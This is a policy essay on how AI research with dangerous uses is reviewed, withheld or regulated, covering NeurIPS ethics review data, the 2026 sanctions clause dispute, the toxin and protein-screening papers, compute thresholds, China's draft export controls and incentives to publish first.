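In 2021 the organisers expanded the ethics review and softened its purpose. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) described the review as "educational, not prohibitive". Ethics reviewers now read flagged papers whether or not they were likely to be accepted, so that every author could learn from the comments. In *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022), the chairs of the next year's review also wrote that they had not designed it to punish or exclude anyone.

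| Year | Ethics reviewers | Main-track papers referred to them | Decisions on ethical grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 22 | 13 | 4 rejected, 7 accepted on conditions |
| 2021 | 105 | 265 | 1 rejected, 8 accepted on conditions |
| 2022 | 128 | 419 | Ethics chairs recommended rejection or conditions for 4 papers in a separate track for datasets |

In 2021, the organisers rejected one main-track paper because its authors could not realistically make the required changes before the final deadline. They also rejected a paper from the new datasets track, partly on ethical grounds. All eight authors who received conditions met them.

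Some of the problems reviewers raised in 2021 were about publication itself. Authors had published attacks on working systems without properly warning the people who ran them. Others had built generators of realistic text, faces or voices without much thought about disinformation. In some cases the ethics reviewers recommended that authors restrict who could get their data or code, but they did this paper by paper, without a general rule.

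Reviewers struggled to agree on which papers had a problem. In an experiment, the organisers sent each of 882 papers to two separate committees. One set of committees flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. Random flagging would have produced less than one match on average (23 × 22 ÷ 882 ≈ 0.6), so the reviewers were not flagging at random. Still, a paper that one committee flagged had only about a one in seven chance of being flagged by the other.

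The specialists did better, but they still disagreed on about 26% of the papers that two ethics reviewers read. Both found an ethical problem in about 39%, and neither did in about 35%. Late in the process, the chairs searched for keywords to find papers on surveillance and face generation that nobody had flagged. If NeurIPS had attached heavy penalties to these flags, an author's punishment would have depended largely on who reviewed the paper.

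Bengio and colleagues also give some evidence of what authors wrote about the risks of their work. For nearly half of the papers with two ethics reviews, both reviewers thought the authors had not acknowledged the problem, and for another third, one reviewer thought so. Someone had already flagged these papers, so authors in general probably did better. The reviewers often asked only for a fuller discussion.

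The 2020 call for papers stated plainly that NeurIPS could reject papers on ethical grounds, but by 2022 even this power had become uncertain. Luccioni and colleagues reported people asking whether an ethical problem alone could justify rejecting a sound paper. The chairs wanted to establish norms about harm and dual use without penalizing authors, partly because laws and ethical standards differ between countries. For example, they did not require approval from a research ethics board, because researchers in some countries have much less access to one.

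The chairs wrote that Microsoft, DeepMind and Stanford had started similar reviews and cited NeurIPS as an impetus. An employer's review can stop a paper before anyone outside has read it, so these reviews may matter more than the conference's own. But the chairs were describing the influence of their own project, and they gave no figures on what those reviews stopped.

### The checklist and the code of ethics

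Since 2021 authors have filled in a checklist, and they no longer have to write a separate section on broader impacts. In its handbook, NeurIPS (2026) still asks them to consider possible harms, which they may discuss anywhere in the paper. The checklist is compulsory and covers reproducibility, transparency, research ethics and effects on society. The organisers may reject a paper without considering its merits if it does not meet the submission requirements.

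The NeurIPS code of ethics, first drafted in 2022, goes further than the checklist. It bars research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal, but the ban does not cover a general training method that would also improve a weapon. The code also prohibits circulating work that facilitates illegal activity, without specifying which country's law applies. Most of its other points ask authors to "consider" or "communicate" a risk.

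NeurIPS can reject a paper that breaks the code or revoke its publication after the conference. It can also tell other conferences and the author's employer, and penalise the author at future conferences. These penalties make the code binding on people who submit papers. Their wording is almost identical to that of the penalties for authors who secretly arrange favourable reviews, which suggests that nobody designed them with hazardous results in mind.

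The code also contains two provisions that can conflict. Authors should release models with a high risk of misuse only with safeguards, such as conditions that users must accept. They should also include enough information for others to reproduce their results, which may mean their source code, data or model weights. The code does not specify which provision takes priority.

### What a rejected author can still do

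Papers submitted to NeurIPS are often already public, and authors can leave them online after a rejection. The conference's own template has an option for preprints with the authors' names. NeurIPS sent authors its 2026 decisions on 24 September, at least two months after they had submitted. If a team posted its paper on arXiv the day it submitted, readers would have had all that time to copy the method before any rejection.

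The author can also submit the paper to another conference. Rejection carries little stigma, since NeurIPS turned down four papers in five in 2020, and *My Criteria for Reviewing Papers* calls the conference's decisions "something of a weighted dice roll". A company can skip conferences and publish a technical report on its own website. Rejection mainly hurts students and junior researchers who need the credit.

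As with trial registration, the threat of rejection works better at getting authors to add information. Authors who want to get into NeurIPS will fill in a checklist, and the organisers can see whether they have answered it.

### What researchers wanted in 2019

Researchers seemed open to some kind of review before NeurIPS introduced its own. Between 16 September and 13 October 2019, while OpenAI was still holding back the full GPT-2, Baobao Zhang and five colleagues surveyed researchers whose papers had been accepted by NeurIPS or the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Of the 3,030 they emailed, 524 (17%) answered at least some of the questions. About 80% of respondents worked at universities and 35% in industry (some did both), compared with 68% and 36% of a sample of non-respondents.

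In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang's team defined pre-publication review as a strong norm or policy of discussing the ethics of publishing potentially harmful work. The discussion had to include the lead and senior authors, last at least an hour and be able to change the outcome, for instance by leading the researchers to withhold part of the work. Zhang's team then asked survey respondents whether universities, companies and governments that do machine-learning research should practise such review, given its cost.

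Of the 373 researchers in the results for this question, 59% agreed, 33% disagreed and 6% didn't know. Only 20% agreed strongly. The question had no neutral option, which may have pushed some undecided people to take a side.

This is support for a fairly mild kind of review. Under the definition, the authors could talk for an hour without involving anyone outside the team, then publish everything. A researcher could agree with the statement and still strongly oppose a conference or government blocking the paper.

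The survey also asked how openly researchers should share different parts of their work. A score of 5 meant they must share that part every time, 4 that they need a very strong reason not to, and 3 that others should encourage them to share it.

| Part of the research | Average score |
|---|---|
| General description of the methods | 4.81 |
| Results | 4.63 |
| Detailed description of the methods | 4.52 |
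| Algorithms | 4.30 |
| Code | 3.74 |
| Training data | 3.54 |
| Trained model | 3.46 |

84% of respondents thought authors must always share a general description of their methods, but only 22% thought they must always share the trained model. So in 2019, a rule that let authors withhold weights would have met much less resistance than one that removed methods from papers. But letting them withhold weights would not have stopped the Brown students from rebuilding GPT-2.

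Opinion about sharing models also varied by background. Respondents with a first degree from Asia gave the trained model an average score of 4.04, compared with 3.16 for those with one from North America. The groups were small (45 and 34 people), but the difference suggests that support for a rule on withholding weights would have varied by region.

The researchers trusted scientific associations more than any other kind of organisation to shape AI in the public interest, giving them an average score of 2.12 out of 3. Technology companies averaged 0.98, the US government 0.94 and the Chinese government 0.38. Researchers would have accepted a publication rule more easily if it were enforced by a body like the one that runs NeurIPS than by a government.

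These answers are seven years old and predate ChatGPT, so they are weak evidence of what researchers think in 2026. Concern about safety was already growing when Zhang's team did the survey. In 2019, 68% wanted AI safety to get more priority, up from 47% in a similar 2016 survey, although the two surveys defined safety differently. Researchers who want more safety research may not want a rule on publication.

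### The sanctions clause

On 23 March 2026 the foundation that runs NeurIPS released a handbook in which it said it could not provide "services", including peer review and publication, to people representing organisations under US sanctions. The foundation is based in California and has to obey US law. According to Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026), NeurIPS had never explicitly tied submissions to sanctions before.

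The clause also covered anyone NeurIPS "reasonably believes" to be affiliated with a sanctioned organisation, according to the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times. The newspaper put the number of listed Chinese entities at 873. A Reuters report in The Standard (2026) named the telecoms company Huawei, a past sponsor of the conference, and the chipmaker SMIC among those affected.

Chinese scientific societies reacted within two days. On 25 March the China Computer Federation asked researchers to stop submitting papers to NeurIPS or working for it, and threatened to drop NeurIPS from its list of recommended conferences. The Chinese Association of Automation called for a boycott the next day and planned to remove NeurIPS from its own list. On 27 March the China Association for Science and Technology, the country's largest federation of scientists, stopped accepting applications for money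 to attend and said it would no longer count papers accepted at NeurIPS 2026 as representative work in its evaluations.

NeurIPS apologised the same day. In a statement on the *2026 Conference* page, the organisers blamed a miscommunication with their lawyers. They had linked to a government sanctions tool that covered many more restrictions than the NeurIPS Foundation had to follow. They changed the link and wrote that the policy now matched those of the two main computing societies, the ACM and the IEEE, and their own past practice. By early April the handbook's eligibility section was a single line referring authors to US State Department guidelines.

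The organisers had an incentive to call the clause a mistake, but their explanation is plausible. If the ACM and the IEEE were complying with the same law under a narrower policy, NeurIPS probably didn't need a broader one. The organisers still welcomed only "compliant" institutions and individuals, so they had narrowed the exclusion to what they believed the law required.

The IEEE had been through something similar in 2019. On 22 May it barred employees of Huawei and 68 affiliates from reviewing or seeing other people's unpublished papers. It lifted the restrictions about a week later, according to Synced's *NeurIPS Paper Reviews Released, Controversies Resurface*.

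### How far the clause tests a safety rule

NeurIPS can punish authors because universities, funders and employers value its papers, but those institutions can stop doing so. The China Association for Science and Technology controlled some of the money and credit that made a NeurIPS paper valuable, and it withdrew both for its own purposes. A researcher who gets no credit for a paper at home has less reason to fear rejection. The conference also needs volunteers to review thousands of submissions, so the call to stop working for it was a serious threat.

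Rivalry between countries therefore limits a conference in a way it did not limit NIH, whose grant holders had few other sources of money. If Chinese researchers left NeurIPS for conferences at home, a NeurIPS rule on hazardous papers would no longer apply to them and would put the authors who stayed at a disadvantage, the problem Joliot raised in 1939.

However, the episode is an imperfect test of a safety rule, mainly because the clause excluded people for where they worked. A safety rule would apply to a paper's contents, so a Huawei engineer and a Stanford student could both comply with it. Chinese societies objected to a list that one government had written, and they might have accepted a list of hazards they had helped write. The organisers also had no reason to defend a clause they had not meant to adopt, and they might have held out longer for a rule they believed in.

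In other respects, a safety rule would be harder to maintain than the sanctions clause. US law required at least some exclusions, and an organiser could check an author's employer against a list in seconds. A safety rule would have neither advantage. Critics of a decision could accuse the American foundation that runs NeurIPS of using safety as a pretext, and if reviewers disagreed as often as they did in 2021, they would find the accusation hard to disprove.

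### Proposals for more disclosure

In 2026 some researchers wanted NeurIPS to demand more openness from frontier developers. In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) argue that companies publish claims that a model is safe enough to release but withhold what others would need to check those claims, such as the test questions and scoring rules. The proposal would cover papers that make such claims about models above a certain compute threshold, and papers that report tests of dangerous abilities in any model.

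Authors would list each safety claim and assign it to one of three levels. In an invented example from the proposal, a company reports that training its model to refuse dangerous requests has made the model safer.

- On a public test, the model now refuses 94% of requests, up from 71%. Anyone can check this, so the company publishes the test materials.
- On 2,400 secret questions about weapons, the model stays below the company's danger threshold. Publishing the questions could help an attacker, so a confidential panel reads them and reports publicly on whether the evidence is adequate.
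- Ninety days of monitoring found no worsening of incidents. The company cannot show the records to anyone, so it may mention this only as background and not as a reason for releasing the model.

The panel would have five to seven members, drawn from government AI safety institutes and from academics with no ties to the companies. It would take at most five papers a year to start. A paper could be rejected without review if its author claimed secrecy in bad faith.

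Vishwarupe and colleagues consider the objection that companies can publish their safety claims elsewhere. They reply that companies submit important work to NeurIPS because peer review gives it a legitimacy that a corporate report lacks. This may be true of company researchers' academic-style papers, but frontier developers already announce models without peer review, and customers still buy them. NeurIPS could withhold its endorsement from a company, which would matter most if regulators gave weight to peer review.

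The lack of outside checking seems to be a problem. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, a July 2026 proposal for a code covering the whole field of safety research, includes a pilot check of ten papers. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its main claim. The sample is so small that the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28%, and one person, who also wrote the code, judged all ten. Several institutions would need to adopt the code together, because researchers who followed it alone would do more work than their competitors for no reward.

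These proposals would require a company that wanted credit for a safety claim to show its evidence to someone, whereas the GPT-2 release and the bird flu dispute were about disclosing less. The confidential panel is meant to satisfy both demands by letting outsiders check a dangerous test without making it public. To run one, NeurIPS would need secure systems and legal agreements that it does not have.

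The panel would not decide whether a hazardous method should be published. Authors would have to list their safety claims, but the scheme would not cover a paper that described a dangerous new technique without making a safety claim or reporting a test of dangerous abilities. Only the existing code of ethics would apply to such a paper.

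## Two AI papers on toxins and the difficulty of defining restricted research

NeurIPS reviewers often disagreed about which papers posed an ethical problem, partly because nobody had described hazardous AI research precisely enough for them to recognise it. However, two groups that used AI to study toxic substances, and published in 2022 and 2025, knew quite well which details of their work were dangerous, and both withheld part of it. They could do this because chemists and biologists had already settled what counted as dangerous.

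### The drug-discovery comment of 2022

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals is a small company that uses machine learning to look for new medicines. Its software normally avoids molecules that are likely to be poisonous. The Swiss government's laboratory for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons invited the company to discuss, at a 2021 conference, how others might misuse such software. To prepare, the company's scientists set their software to look for toxic molecules instead, and it proposed some. They did not make any of them.

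Urbina, Lentzos, Invernizzi and colleagues (2022) described this in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, a three-page comment in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. They left out the details of their approach but made them available during the journal's review, so reviewers could check a claim that readers could not. Vishwarupe and colleagues later wanted a confidential panel to do roughly the same for NeurIPS.

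The authors seem to have decided themselves what to withhold, and no outside body manages access to it. The company sells its software, so it can choose its customers, and it planned to restrict any model it opened to the public. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, the authors also proposed waiting lists for easily misused models, data and code, which would require users to prove their credentials before getting access.

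Withholding the details offered limited protection. The authors acknowledged that comparable software and data were already public, and that they could erase the molecules but not the knowledge of how to produce them again. By publishing, they also told people that it could be done, an example of the attention hazard that Ovadya and Whittlestone described. They published because hardly anyone in drug discovery had publicly discussed the danger. Although they had worked on toxic chemicals for years, they had not thought of it themselves until the invitation arrived, and researchers are unlikely to write a rule about a hazard they have not considered.

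### Managed access to the 2025 *Science* paper

Many companies that make DNA to order for laboratories check the orders for anything linked to a dangerous organism or toxin. In 2023 Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft found that AI tools for designing proteins could be used to get past these checks. Horvitz, the company's chief scientific officer, was preparing a case study for a workshop at the University of Washington that October. Greg McKelvey, then the biosecurity lead at the US National Security Council, brought their paper to the workshop and advised them not to distribute it, according to The Tech (2025), a student newspaper.

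The Microsoft team delayed public disclosure until there was a fix, as computer-security researchers often do. Horvitz's October 2025 article for Microsoft, *When AI Meets Biology*, describes ten months of confidential work with DNA companies and biosecurity organisations to improve the checks. Around July 2024 the team told the industry's consortium, which now has more than 40 members in ten countries. The team posted a cautious preprint that December, and *Science* published a fuller version in October 2025.

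Deciding what to publish took much longer than fixing the flaw. In a Microsoft Research podcast, Wittmann recalled that all the major screening systems had a fix within two weeks and that the team had written and extended its paper within a couple of months. The team then spent a year and a half to two years deciding what the paper should contain. Some of the officials and specialists it consulted would have shared nothing, because an engineered epidemic could be so terrible, while others thought nobody could build defences without the information. When the team submitted the paper, the reviewers at *Science* asked for some of the details it had left out.

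The bird flu papers had raised the same difficulty, but in 2012 nobody could quickly set up a system for choosing approved readers. The Microsoft team had the time and money to build one. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit, runs it. Researchers who want the data or code give their identity, affiliation and purpose, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. Approved researchers sign an agreement that includes a promise of secrecy. The committee gives its reasons to anyone it refuses, and they can reply.

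The team sorted the withheld material into three tiers by how much it might help someone do harm. For each item, it asked whether publication would let that person do anything they couldn't already do with public tools. Shevlane and Dafoe had recommended the same comparison. Tessa Alexanian, the technical lead at IBBIS and a co-author of the paper, said this comparison let the team release more than it otherwise would have. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the system permanently. The arrangement also allows the material to be released if the risk falls, and passed to another organisation if IBBIS closes.

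Microsoft, one of the system's designers, believes that *Science* is the first leading journal to formally endorse this kind of tiered access. Alexanian was still talking about piloting the system when the paper came out. The arrangement still shows that a journal will accept a paper with missing details if another body can supply them to qualified readers. But that body needs funding, and few authors work for a company that can provide an endowment.

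### What chemistry and biology supplied

Both papers dealt with harms that people outside AI had identified long before the research began. Of the 72 proteins the Microsoft team tested, 62 were toxins already subject to export controls or similar concern, and the other ten came from viruses, so the team did not have to decide for itself what was dangerous. Urbina and colleagues wrote about the kind of substance that an international treaty bans as a weapon.

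Both groups also had people they could consult. A government laboratory had asked the drug company the question that led to its discovery. The DNA companies had screening staff and a consortium through which competitors already shared advice, and the White House had officials responsible for biosecurity. A researcher who discovers a better way to imitate voices has no obvious equivalent contacts.

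Physical production gave defenders another advantage. Alexanian pointed out that a biological design cannot hurt anyone until someone makes it, so a company that makes DNA can refuse an order. A phishing email does not require a manufacturer. The delay was also useful because defenders had something to fix, which was not true of the bird flu papers.

The definition is becoming less reliable even in biology. DNA companies mostly look for resemblance to known toxins and pathogens. *Beyond sequence similarity* (2026) argues that they should also judge what a sequence can do, because AI tools can produce harmful designs that do not resemble anything on a list. Wittmann went further and said that no protein is bad in itself. He thinks most safeguards should cover the whole process of making a protein, because a model that designs useful proteins well will also design harmful ones well.

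### A method with one text for every use

In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, a neural network design that they tested mainly on translation. It helps a program work out which words in a passage relate to each other. Most of today's language models use it.

A committee reviewing the transformer paper before publication could not have made it safe by removing dangerous details, because people building translation programs and people building programs to write scam messages needed the same description of the network. The committee could only have approved or suppressed the whole paper.

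IBBIS's system would not have helped either. Almost every machine-learning researcher had a legitimate reason to read about the transformer, so the committee would have had to admit thousands of people, any of whom might have passed it on. Delaying publication would also not have helped, because there was no flaw to fix in the meantime. OpenAI did not become worried about GPT-2, a transformer, until 2019, after other researchers had spent two years building on the design.

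A cheaper training method would create the same difficulty. The Brown University students used about $50,000 worth of computing to copy GPT-2. A published method that halved the cost of training would have saved them about $25,000, and it would have saved a government propaganda office the same amount. A reviewer could estimate the saving fairly well, but could not tell from the paper who would benefit from it most.

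### Hagendorff's criteria for forbidden knowledge

Thilo Hagendorff, an ethics researcher at the University of Tübingen, tried to give AI its own definition of restricted research. *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* (Hagendorff, 2019) uses "forbidden knowledge" to mean knowledge considered too sensitive, dangerous or taboo to produce or share. He set aside knowledge forbidden for religious reasons or because it was obtained unethically, and considered only knowledge with dangerous consequences. He proposed judging it by five criteria: the size of the harm, how soon it could happen, how easily people could get the knowledge, how much skill they would need, and whether anyone would foresee the misuse.

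The table below applies his criteria to both kinds of paper.

| Criterion | The toxin papers | The transformer paper, as of 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the harm | Deaths, possibly many | Anything from spam to damage across a society, depending on what others built |
| How soon | Possibly soon, since comparable software was public | Unclear, because most uses needed further research |
| Ease of access | Partial, because the authors withheld some of the material | Complete once the paper was out, though large models were expensive to train |
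| Skill needed | Knowledge of biology or chemistry as well as computing | Expert knowledge at first, and very little once someone had built a product |
| Awareness of misuse | High among specialists after the authors' warnings | Probably low |

A reviewer could use these answers to decide whether to publish the toxin papers, but for the transformer, the most important answers depend on work that nobody had done yet. Hagendorff did not set a cut-off or explain how to weigh the criteria against each other, so two reviewers could agree on every row and still disagree about publication. One row of his table confusingly puts classified and hard-to-obtain knowledge under "high" ease of access.

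The danger of publishing a finding changes over time. Publishing the Microsoft paper would have been much more dangerous in October 2023, when the checks could not catch the redesigned proteins, than it was in October 2025. A fixed rule based on the paper's subject would have treated both dates the same.

Hagendorff accepted that most machine learning is general-purpose and thought it misguided to restrict basic research in the field. He concluded that it was reasonable to restrict only very specific kinds of applied research, such as work on fake video and audio, and even this worried him because it limits scientific freedom. He also wanted a state AI agency that would keep some sensitive information secret and teach the public about the risks.

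One of his examples suggests that a hazard can be clear outside biology. In 2019, two researchers described a program that beat professional players at six-player poker. They published an outline of its steps but withheld the full code because they thought it could harm online poker. Since the program did only one thing, they knew who might cheat and who would lose money. Narrow uses seem to make a hazard easy to describe, and toxins are one of the clearest cases.

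But researchers may still want to publish something they know to be dangerous. Hagendorff cites a 2019 article by Maurice Chiodo and Toby Clifton about asking mathematicians whether they would publish a dangerous algorithm, such as a fast way to factor large numbers, which would break RSA encryption. The mathematicians typically answered that they would put it on arXiv immediately because they had a right to publish their mathematics. This is an anecdote, not a survey, but it suggests that defining the hazard precisely would not be enough to restrain researchers.

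### Counting operations instead of judging papers

Governments have mostly avoided defining dangerous AI research and have instead set limits based on the size of a model. One such limit is a compute threshold, a legal trigger set by the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The best-known threshold is 10²⁶ operations, or 1 followed by 26 zeros. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each doing 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, would reach it in about 116 days.

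ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, traces the figure to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, an American export regulation, also used it, as does SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. According to ChinaTalk, the Diffusion Rule ended in May 2025, but the Commerce Department did not formally rescind it until 16 November 2026. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) quotes the department's statement that the rule "has never been enforced".

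Counting operations is attractive because a company can estimate the total before training starts, and an inspector could check it against records of the chips. It also requires no agreement on what the model might be used for. More operations tend to produce a more capable model, although the number does not measure danger.

A compute threshold would probably have missed both toxin papers, since the drug company ran its model on its own server and the Microsoft team used public design tools. Yet it could cover a large model that forecasts the weather. The threshold is also somewhat arbitrary. The 10,000 chips in the example would have done 8.6 × 10²⁵ operations after 100 days, and a company that stopped there would be exempt.

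Better methods weaken the threshold further. Suppose that each year researchers halve the number of operations needed for the same ability. A model that takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations today would take 5 × 10²⁵ in two years and fall below the threshold without becoming less capable. The papers describing those methods would not trigger the threshold, because it applies only to models.

### China's three tests

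On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of export-controlled technologies. For large models, a company would need a licence to export the core technology if the model met any one of three tests:

- training took at least 10²⁶ operations
- the model has at least two trillion parameters
- its abilities are at a "global leading level", which the draft explains as a place in the world's top ten.

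Core technology includes a model's weights, source code and design, and techniques for training it or running it faster. The draft therefore covers methods that AI researchers describe in papers, which a threshold on weights alone would not. The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026) warned companies to check whether they were supplying any of these techniques, even without a complete model.

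The operations test had no effect on existing Chinese models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, put the largest Chinese training runs at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold. The runs are this small partly because Chinese laboratories are short of chips. To save computing, many build models that use only a small part of their network for each task. Judging by its name, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B has 2.4 trillion parameters but uses about 95 billion of them, or 4%, at a time. ChinaTalk points out that counting training operations makes such models look weaker than they are.

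Counting parameters suits these models better. By ChinaTalk's count, four Chinese models passed two trillion, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. But a company could stop at 1.9 trillion to avoid the rule. The limit could also become outdated quickly. In September Alibaba announced plans for models with five to ten trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). If that size became ordinary, the rule would apply to ordinary models. The test would also not cover harmful small models. Even the full GPT-2 had less than a thousandth of the two trillion parameters.

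The ranking test will not go out of date, because there will always be a top ten. It would probably have covered GPT-2 in early 2019. But the draft does not name an organisation to do the ranking, and different rankings often disagree. The draft lists overall performance, specialised abilities, worldwide use, safety and training efficiency among the possible grounds for ranking. Even if everyone agreed on one ranking for each of these five, as many as 50 models could qualify. A weak but cheap model might need a licence because many people use it, and another model might need one because it is among the safest in the world.

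The ranking test also has a timing problem. Outside organisations usually test a model after its release, so a company may not know that its model ranks in the top ten until people have already downloaded it. A competitor's release that week could also move a model into or out of the top ten.

The tests make more sense if the aim is to protect valuable technology. ChinaTalk classes the controls on frontier models as mainly about intellectual property, and large or highly ranked models tend to be valuable whether or not they are dangerous. A commerce ministry spokesperson instead cited the risk of attacks on infrastructure, defence industries and government systems, but a small model built to help with such an attack could meet none of the three tests.

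Other entries in the draft do name specific hazards. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists a ban on exporting AI systems that write malicious code and could attack critical infrastructure. This is the kind of narrow, applied category that Hagendorff thought workable. But the draft would also require a licence to export systems that detect fake media with at least 98% accuracy. Such detectors mostly help people protect themselves, so this requirement could restrict a defence.

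The draft also classifies some models by their training data. Companies could not export models trained on China's "core data", and would need a licence for many of those trained on "important data". Jincheng Tongda & Neal note an exemption for models whose training data is no more than 0.1% important data, if the company meets several other conditions. An outsider could not easily tell from the finished model whether the share was 0.05% or 0.5%, so officials would depend heavily on the company's records.

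### What the Chinese draft leaves uncovered

Shivam (2026) reports in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that using a model through a website, app or API would not count as an export. Someone abroad could therefore ask a covered model for help with a scam without anyone needing a licence, though the company running the model could watch for abuse.

Weights and methods that are already public would also be exempt. ChinaTalk notes that this gives companies a reason to rush out new models before the rule becomes final, which a rule against dangerous releases should discourage. The commerce ministry promised to clear unreleased open-source technology as soon as a company files its application. If it clears every application immediately, officials would be recording releases rather than reviewing them, although it is unclear how the ministry would apply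 the promise in practice.

The draft's effect on research papers is less certain. On 3 December 2026, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the draft as a proposal, and explained that it exempts AI technology that has entered the public domain through academic papers. This protects published methods, but a new method is not public until its paper appears, so a laboratory might need permission to send the manuscript to a foreign journal. A Dutch court took a similar view of Ron Fouchier's bird flu paper in 2013.

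An interim requirement to register exports of the listed technologies has applied since 16 October, and Akin considers its scope unsettled. The registration form has a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-source releases. If officials applied the rules to manuscripts, a company with a two-trillion-parameter model might have to register a new training technique before submitting a paper about it abroad, while a student who developed the same technique on a small model could post an identical description online without registering it.

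## Company secrecy and the rewards for publishing first

A student who finds a cheaper way to train a model usually wants to post it online quickly, while a company may prefer to keep the same method secret. A publication norm for the whole field would have to work for both.

### Credit for being first

In 1957 the sociologist Robert Merton argued that scientists cannot charge people for using a law of nature, so the only property they have in a discovery is other people's recognition that they made it. Scientists call the claim to have been first "priority" and losing it to a rival "getting scooped". The economist Ryan Hill explains in Kellogg Insight's *Scientists Don’t Want to Get Scooped—and It’s Hurting Science* that academics turn this recognition into jobs and salaries.

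Researchers get no priority for a discovery they keep secret, so the priority system rewards them for disclosing their findings. It also penalizes anyone who waits, which is a problem for a publication norm. The size of this penalty is hard to measure because researchers who lose a race often abandon the project and leave no record of it.

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, studied structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Journals require them to upload each structure to a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, before a paper appears. The archive hides the structure until publication, usually for two to six months, so Hill and Stein could identify teams that had solved the same protein's structure without knowing about each other. They found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5% of all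 projects.

The losing teams' papers received 21% fewer citations than the winners' and were nearly 20% less likely to appear in a top-ten journal. On average, the losing paper still received 44% of the pair's combined citations. The 822 structural biologists Hill and Stein surveyed expected much larger losses.

| | What biologists expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a rival publishes first while a journal is handling the paper | 27% | 3% |
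| Chance of still publishing afterwards | 67% | 85% |
| Citations lost compared with the winner | 59% | 21% |

Multiplying the first and last rows gives a rough estimate of the share of citations a paper can expect to lose to the risk of being beaten. For biologists, that share is about 16% using the survey answers (0.27 × 0.59) and about 0.6% using the measured figures. Researchers may therefore resist a delay more strongly than the actual risk justifies.

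Losing a race to publish hurts newcomers more than experienced scientists. Scientists who lost a race received 20% fewer citations to their later work, and the drop was 34% for newcomers and 16% for experienced scientists. When a well-known laboratory beat an obscure one, it received 65% of the citations to the two papers, but an obscure laboratory that beat a well-known one received only 46%. A rule that delayed everyone's papers equally would probably hurt students most.

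Most of the penalty came from which journal published the paper. When Hill and Stein compared papers in the same journal, the difference in citations shrank to 4%. Editors could therefore remove much of the penalty for waiting, and some journals now still consider a paper for a grace period after a rival has published. An AI conference could make the same promise to authors who delayed a paper for a safety review.

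These estimates may not carry over to AI. A protein has one correct shape, whereas two AI teams working on the same problem usually produce different methods, so the second team might lose less. But 80% of the biologists in the survey rarely or never shared preprints. AI researchers share them routinely, so an author who held a paper back for six months would probably run a much higher risk of being scooped than 3%. Hill and Stein also measured the loss from publishing second, which is smaller than the loss from never publishing, since a paper that is withheld permanently gets no citations.

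### The price of not publishing

Companies can pay scientists to keep their research secret. The economist Scott Stern studied how much this costs in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), using job offers made to biologists finishing postdoctoral posts. He expected two opposite effects on pay. Scientists who enjoy publishing might accept less pay for the freedom to do it. But a company that takes part in open science also hears about useful discoveries earlier, and it might share the extra profit with its staff.

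Stern compared different job offers made to the same biologist and found that companies that let their scientists publish offered lower salaries, by about 25% in the estimate other economists usually cite. Comparing offers made to different people could have hidden this gap, because the best scientists tend to get better offers of every kind. If the 25% estimate is right, a biologist would consider $75,000 with permission to publish roughly as good as $100,000 without it. Stern's sample was small, and he studied biologists more than twenty years ago.

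Scientists also differ widely in how much they would want to be paid to give up publishing. In *The Price of Silence*, Henry Sauermann and Michael Roach asked 1,400 junior life scientists about industry jobs that allowed or restricted publishing. Some would have given up publishing for no extra pay. Those who saw papers mainly as a way to get a better job wanted less compensation than those who wanted to advance knowledge. More able and better-trained scientists wanted more compensation. The jobs were hypothetical, but the answers suggest that a secretive company can fill its posts by picking people who care less about publishing and paying extra for some of the others.

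### What AI companies stopped publishing

When OpenAI started in December 2015, it promised to strongly encourage its researchers to publish. A few weeks later, Ilya Sutskever wrote to his co-founder Elon Musk that it would be fine not to share the science as AI became more powerful. He thought sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment. OpenAI published the email in 2024, during a legal dispute with Musk.

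In 2019 OpenAI held back GPT-2's weights but described how it had built the model. Its 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the number of parameters, 175 billion, and the mixture of training data. In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size and design, the hardware, the amount of computing, the training method and how it had assembled the data, citing both competition and safety. Sutskever, by then chief scientist, told The Verge that safety was not yet as important a reason as competition. That is unusually direct evidence of motive, because a company that wants to look responsible would rather cite safety. OpenAI disclosed some training metrics in November 2026.

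Google DeepMind also became more secretive. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing current and former researchers, reported that the laboratory had tightened its review of papers and could delay "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. One researcher said they could not imagine the company publishing the 2017 transformer paper now. Some said managers had blocked research that made Gemini models look worse than competitors' models. Google replied that its policies preserved researchers' ability to publish. It still publishes many papers.

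DeepMind's review is binding on its staff. It resembles the pre-publication check that Partnership on AI recommended, and it could catch a hazardous paper. But the researchers described its main purpose as protecting Google's position. A manager could use the same procedure to stop a paper that warned the public about one of the company's models.

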